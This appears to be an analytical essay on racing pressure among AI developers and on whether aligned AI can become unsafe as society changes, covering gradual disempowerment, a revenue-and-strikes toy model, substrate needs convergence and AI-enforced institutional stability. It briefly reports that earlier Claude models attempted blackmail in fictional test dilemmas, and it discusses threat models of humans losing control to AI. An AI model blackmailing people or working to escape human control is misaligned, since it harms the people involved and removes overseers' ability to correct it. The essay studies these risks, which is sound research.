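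AI companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading developers signed a letter saying that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* links this pressure to the gap between the 14 days that Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends.

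One reply is that caution can also attract employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says the companies then became much more interested in these practices. This effect is plausible for inexpensive practices, but the only evidence is his account, and a recruiting advantage may not make up for months of lost sales.

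A more convincing reply is to require everyone to adopt safeguards. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that only a law can secure general compliance, and reports that OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that all developers pause related work whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Similarly, reliability standards for American power companies were once voluntary, and it took the 2003 blackout to get Congress to make them enforceable two years later. Utilities could then no longer save money by ignoring them.

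A law can also distribute its burdens badly. Tech Trenches argues that a newly listed giant can pay for testing and evaluators, and withstand a long wait, much more easily than a small company trying to catch up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that any measure should do little harm if the feared risks never appear, and should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. They are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they mostly recommend preparations, such as better ways to verify an agreement between parties that distrust each other.

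A national law still leaves foreign rivals free to go faster. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first, but Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow, and concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

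## The argument that aligned AI can become unsafe when society changes

A waiting period or a risk assessment for each new model would do little about an old model that goes on behaving as intended while society changes around it. Some researchers think that this could end in catastrophe. Their argument comes down to four premises, which rest on different kinds of support:

| | Premise | Main support |
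|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers show that AI systems are safe under particular social conditions. | Measurement |
| 2 | Wide use of these systems changes those conditions. | Measurement for small changes, judgement for large ones |
| 3 | Some of the changes reinforce one another and have thresholds. | Analogy and mathematical models |
| 4 | The result is hard to reverse. | Analogy and judgement |

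The conclusion that AI systems behaving as intended can still contribute to catastrophe follows only if their safety depended on the conditions that changed. In the imaginary hospital, ending the home visits that caught the discharge program's mistakes makes the program dangerous, while repainting the building doesn't.

The conclusion is also only that catastrophe can happen. Someone who gave the first premise a 90% chance of being true, and the second, third and fourth chances of 80%, 50% and 30%, each assuming the earlier premises hold, would put the chance of all four at about 11%. The last two premises have the weakest evidence and lower that figure the most.

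### The society that safety tests take for granted

Developers can test a model only in today's society or in simulations of others. Models often behave worse when they get tools or longer tasks, so the first premise has good support for changes of that kind. Nobody has measured how a model would behave in a country with mass unemployment or a civil war.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, give a reason to expect aligned AI to become unsafe when society changes. Language models learn from the written record of human life, most of which took place in fairly stable conditions where people benefit from cooperating, so the models cooperate by default. But the same record is full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps, which people used when one side had far more power or had no good way out. Training on human feedback makes the cooperative patterns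 more likely without erasing the others. If this is right, a slide into scarcity and conflict would bring out the behaviour that developers had trained models to avoid.

This is consistent with the blackmail that some earlier Claude models attempted in fictional dilemmas, but so are other explanations. Researchers could test it directly by training similar models on text with different amounts of conflict. Sornette and colleagues also think that developers can't fully eliminate such behaviour. But later Claude models stopped blackmailing in those dilemmas, so training can at least remove such behaviour from a known situation.

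Some developers aim for more than they can test. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values the company wants its models to have. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, the Oversight Board singles out the hope that Claude will be safe and beneficial "across all circumstances". The Board objects that nobody can predict the effects of a technology this powerful, and cites the early optimism about the internet.

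### What wide use has changed so far

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some measurements for the second premise. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' view of reality, replace their value judgements with its own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But they became more common over time, and users rated such conversations higher than others.

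Even a rare problem affects many people when models are this widely used. If people held 100 million conversations a day and one in 2,000 had a severe problem, 50,000 people's conversations could be affected daily. The ratings could also create reinforcing feedback, since a developer who trained models to please users might get more of this behaviour. But the study assessed conversations mainly by their text, so it measured the risk of harm better than actual harm.

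The study also suggests how small effects could spread to the economy. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less faithfully. These teams would then produce a growing share of important work. The argument about society depends on a much larger prediction than this one, that AI will eventually do most of the work for which companies and governments now rely on people.

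### Why institutions have served people

The best-known version of the argument applies even if no AI system misbehaves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and enough consent to keep them cooperating. Culture depended on people to create it and pass it on.

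Laws and elections protect people, but they have been backed by rulers' dependence on people's work and cooperation. A ruler who cancels an election risks a general strike, or soldiers who refuse to shoot. If AI can do the work of both the strikers and the soldiers, the ruler risks much less. Institutions could then drift away from what people want, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and co-authors call this gradual disempowerment and warn that it could become global and permanent, and even lead to human extinction.

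*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the changes are likely to reinforce one another. Companies that automate have more money for lobbying, governments that depend on AI revenue have reason to protect those companies, and AI-made media can make the changes seem normal. Competition makes it hard for anyone to opt out. In a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, one participant argued that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for people to decide will not survive.

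### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose that taxes on people's work bring in 90% of a government's revenue and AI profits bring in the rest. The country has free unions and newspapers, which can organise a general strike large enough to halve the tax from work. The rulers would like to ban them, and would accept losing up to 20% of revenue to be rid of them. But a strike in response to the ban would cut revenue by 45%, so the rulers leave the unions and newspapers alone.

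As AI companies grow, people's share of the revenue falls:

| Share of revenue from people's work | Cost of a strike while unions are free | Cost of a strike after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 22.5% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% |

When people's share falls below 40%, a strike costs the rulers less than tolerance does, and they ban the unions and newspapers. After that, secret organisers can stop only a quarter of the tax from work, so people's share would have to rise above 80% to force the rulers to lift the ban. Between 40% and 80% the country is bistable, and whether the unions and newspapers are banned depends on whether they were already banned when the share entered that range.

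The rulers in this example care only about revenue, and the citizens wait until it is too late. Real voters might act while their share was still 60%. For instance, they could have the AI profits paid directly to citizens, much as Alaska pays its residents a dividend from oil money, so that the government would have to tax people again. That would help only as long as the government respected the citizens' right to the money.

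Oil states are the closest real comparison. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found, using data from 113 countries, that governments that relied on oil tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, as one would expect if a country's history affects what oil does to it. Oil states may understate the danger, because oil revenue replaces only taxes, while capable AI could also replace officials and soldiers.

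### The search for a threshold

No one has located such a threshold in a real society. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and co-authors list finding the thresholds as future research. It adds that no formal framework yet defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) finds a threshold in a simulation of people who can either keep up their own skills or come to depend on AI. The simulation varied AI capability from 0.50 to 0.99 on an arbitrary scale, with 50 runs at each of 50 levels. Human capability stayed above 0.8 as long as AI capability was below 0.80. When AI capability was near 0.85, human capability fell by about 0.12 for each further 0.01 increase in AI capability.

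In the underlying equations, the independent state loses stability smoothly, and only when AI capability reaches 1. The earlier drop comes from random fluctuations, which push people one by one into the basin of dependence. This is the noise-induced tipping that Ashwin and colleagues described.

The model's threshold is the point where human capability falls fastest. Any falling curve has such a point, so finding a threshold under every setting tried is weak evidence of tipping. The two basins are better evidence, but they follow from the equations that the modellers chose. No one knows which real AI system would score 0.85. The model shows that dependence could have a threshold if skills and AI interact as it assumes, but testing that assumption would require measurements of real skills.

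### A weakened society and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. This differs from the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligent AI abruptly destroys humanity or its prospects.

The paper illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society survives all of this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

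This is drift followed by a shock that would once have been harmless. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a shock, and it doesn't have to end in collapse. The economy could keep growing, and people might even be rich.

The two dangers therefore need different measurements, and reducing one can increase the other. Suppose a power company lets AI run its grid. If the AI repairs faults faster than people did, the country can withstand a larger attack. But the workers can no longer threaten to strike, so the government has one less reason to listen to them.

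Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why people could never rebuild. The 2003 blackout, for example, spread quickly but was not permanent.

The story also gives only partial support to the conclusion about aligned AI. An AI that helps a criminal attack a power grid does what its user intended, but not what its developer intended. The job losses and some of the market instability could come from systems that did what both intended.

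### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens people. In both, feedback only makes things worse and the public does nothing. But English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. Countries also differ in their labour laws and control over companies, so a single worldwide outcome is unlikely.

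Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which society's response to the AI it expects becomes strong enough to redirect how companies develop and use AI. This could happen before that AI arrives, so forecasting disempowerment could help to prevent it.

The charge is somewhat too strong against Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and asks at what point balancing feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. The paper also includes resistance to surveillance, but only as something that provokes governments into more surveillance. Jedlička is right, though, that neither account estimates how strong the balancing feedback would be, even though the outcome depends on whether it is stronger than the feedback driving the escalation.

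Resistance can also fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that past escapes don't guarantee another. Timing probably matters most. In the imaginary state, a strike succeeds when people's work provides 60% of revenue and fails when it provides 30%. Jedlička's best reason for optimism is therefore that people may react early, because they have heard the warnings and still have something to bargain with.

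### What would make the loss permanent

The fourth premise requires people to be permanently disempowered. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this happens only if they lose meaningful influence over important decisions and never again have a realistic way to regain it. A long period of bad government is not enough. A country that leaves its tax policy to AI but could take it back after the next election meets neither condition.

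*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for holding AI agents legally responsible, expects people to keep the means of recovery because they will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) doubts that this would be enough. It argues that officials who find human judgement slow will bypass it, so fewer people will practise it, which will make bypassing it seem more sensible the next time. Eventually voters could keep all their rights but lack the expertise to challenge a decision. The paper proposes that there is a threshold beyond which lost human capacity cannot be recovered, but leaves open where it lies.

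The British monarchy shows that someone can keep formal power after losing real influence. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. However, people clearly noticed the monarchy's decline. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed in 1649, and James II lost the throne in 1688. The comparison supports the idea that people could keep a vote that no longer matters, but not that they would fail to notice.

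*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses bargaining theory to analyze when laws would keep protecting people. As AI stops depending on people, its gains from trading with them fall to zero. Laws can still protect people by making the AI lose something in a conflict, but that loss has to stay large compared with what the AI could produce. A fine of 10 deters a company that would gain 5 by breaking the law, but not one that would gain 1,000. If laws still bind AI after people have lost all their leverage, someone or something must be enforcing them, and people's safety then depends on whether that enforcer is aligned.

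This reasoning applies to an AI or a company whose interests differ from people's. One that wants people to flourish would treat them well even if it didn't depend on them. Losing leverage is dangerous, but people don't necessarily lose anything else with it. The paper notes that they would keep what they had if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them.

### The claim that no alignment could last

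Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen defend a much stronger claim, which they call substrate needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material something is made of. Living things need clean water, food and a mild climate, whereas AI needs mines, factories and power stations.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can foresee all the effects of a complex AI system. Some unforeseen effects will help certain parts of the system survive and spread, as in evolution, whatever its designers wanted. Given enough time, even a system that started out aligned will therefore expand the conditions it needs at the expense of the conditions that people need. The critical premise is that preventing this always takes more control than any system can have.

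Critics reply that engineers already keep errors in complicated machines rare, that small errors don't necessarily build up, and that a very capable AI should be better than engineers at controlling errors. If a faulty program spread 1% faster than the normal version in each round of copying, it would need about 1,400 rounds to grow from one copy in a million to half of all copies. A check every 100 rounds would find it while it still made up fewer than three copies in a million.

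Checking works only if the checkers know what to look for. Supporters of the claim point out that aircraft engineers are very good at preventing crashes but hardly try to control how cheap flights change the world, or how those changes affect the next generation of aircraft. This is a fair warning about side effects, but it doesn't establish the critical premise, which compares two quantities that nobody has measured. Imperfect control can be enough, as when a crude thermostat keeps a house warm.

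Another objection is that the same reasoning implies that people are bound to destroy themselves, since they can't foresee all the effects of their actions either. Supporters answer that people hold back because their bodies need a habitable planet. AI might lack that motive for caution, but their answer doesn't rule out that an AI with the right goals could have another.

### How AI could make institutions last

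In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued nearly the opposite, that advanced AI could keep an institution stable for an extremely long time. Institutions usually change because leaders die, successors reinterpret the rules, officials disobey or rivals attack, and premodern states grew more fragile with age. An AI workforce would not age, and every member could have exactly the same goals. The three thought such an institution could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

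Digital copying matters to this argument because an institution can store several copies of its goals and use them to correct errors. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of corruption every year, and that the institution compares its copies once a year and restores any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, most would be corrupted in the same year about once in 3,400 years, and with nine, about once in 80 million years. Evolution needs copying errors that persist, so checks like these would leave much less room for the process that Landry and Ellen describe.

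The calculation assumes that copies go wrong independently. Keeping copies doesn't protect against a mistake in the original goals, because every copy would share it. An exact copy can also become inappropriate when the world changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could preserve detailed simulations of human brains and consult them about new cases, but the technology to do this doesn't exist.

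*Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, names this kind of lasting stability as one of the weakest parts of his case that our century could decide the long-term future. It calls his treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and mentions only informal notes by Riedel in support. The 2022 work is much more thorough, but it is still reasoning about what technology would allow, since nobody has observed such an institution for even a year.

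### What "aligned" would have to mean

A more modest hope is that AI would notice harmful changes in society and help people stop them. Ryan Greenblatt argued this in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. If capable AI systems were truly aligned with individuals, people would ask them what was coming, learn that they were about to lose control, and act differently. At least, shareholders and politicians would use this advice to protect their own power. Power might be concentrated in a few people, which Greenblatt considers a serious danger, but humans would still hold it.

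Kulveit answered that companies and governments build and use most AI, so the systems will serve those institutions. Even powerful individuals often serve the institution they supposedly lead. An AI might politely tell a citizen that the country needs drastic political reform, then explain that it is not allowed to help bring it about.

Good advice may also fail if people have to act together. Steven Byrnes pointed out that if half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues. He proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that gives unwise people what they want will not make them wise. For example, such an AI will expertly help an official follow a bad rule to the letter if the official asks how to do so.

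Much of this disagreement depends on whom the AI is aligned with. In the imaginary state, the rulers start planning to ban unions as people's share of revenue nears 40%. Different kinds of alignment would lead an AI to respond differently:

| What the AI is aligned with | Its likely response to the plan |
|---|---|
| The instructions of its user, a minister | Drafts the ban |
| The interests of the government | Recommends the ban |
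| The interests of one citizen | Warns that citizen, who still needs others to act |
| The long-term interests of everyone | Refuses to help and warns the public |

The usual definition of "aligned", behaving as developers and users intend under tested conditions, covers the first two rows, and it is hard to deny that such systems can become unsafe when society changes. If "aligned" means the last row and the AI is capable enough, that conclusion is false almost by definition. But to build such an AI, developers would have to know what is in everyone's long-term interest and be able to check that a model would pursue it in a society that does not yet exist.

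Anthropic aims for something in between. In *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, Belshaw highlights Anthropic's request that Claude not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic. Askell and colleagues also give high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, so Claude may refuse to take part but should not seize control to prevent the ban. Refusals would act as balancing feedback, like soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. They would be much less effective if the minister could switch to a competitor's model that would comply.

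### Whether lasting stability would be good

An AI that protects society from harmful changes has to judge which changes are harmful. In 1800 many respectable people regarded the abolition of slavery as a threat to the social order, and an AI with their values might have prevented abolition for centuries. A dictator could use the methods of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman as easily as a democracy could, so making a regime more resilient is good only if the regime itself is good.

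In a comment on Kulveit's post about the paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether gradual and peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost much of its influence through the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it.

But the aristocrats lost power to other people, whose lives mattered as much as theirs. If people lost power to AI systems that felt nothing, no one would benefit from holding it. If the systems could feel, the comparison would be more persuasive. The aristocrats also kept much of their property, under laws they still had some part in making. The people described in the fourth premise could not count on that.

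Calling the outcome a catastrophe is therefore partly a value judgement. Someone who cares mainly about comfort might accept a future where people are rich, safe and powerless, while someone who thinks self-government matters for its own sake would not. Both could still agree to protect the arrangements that let people change their minds later, such as free elections, a free press and the ability to switch an AI system off. This would leave most of society free to change, though people would have to decide who enforces those arrangements.
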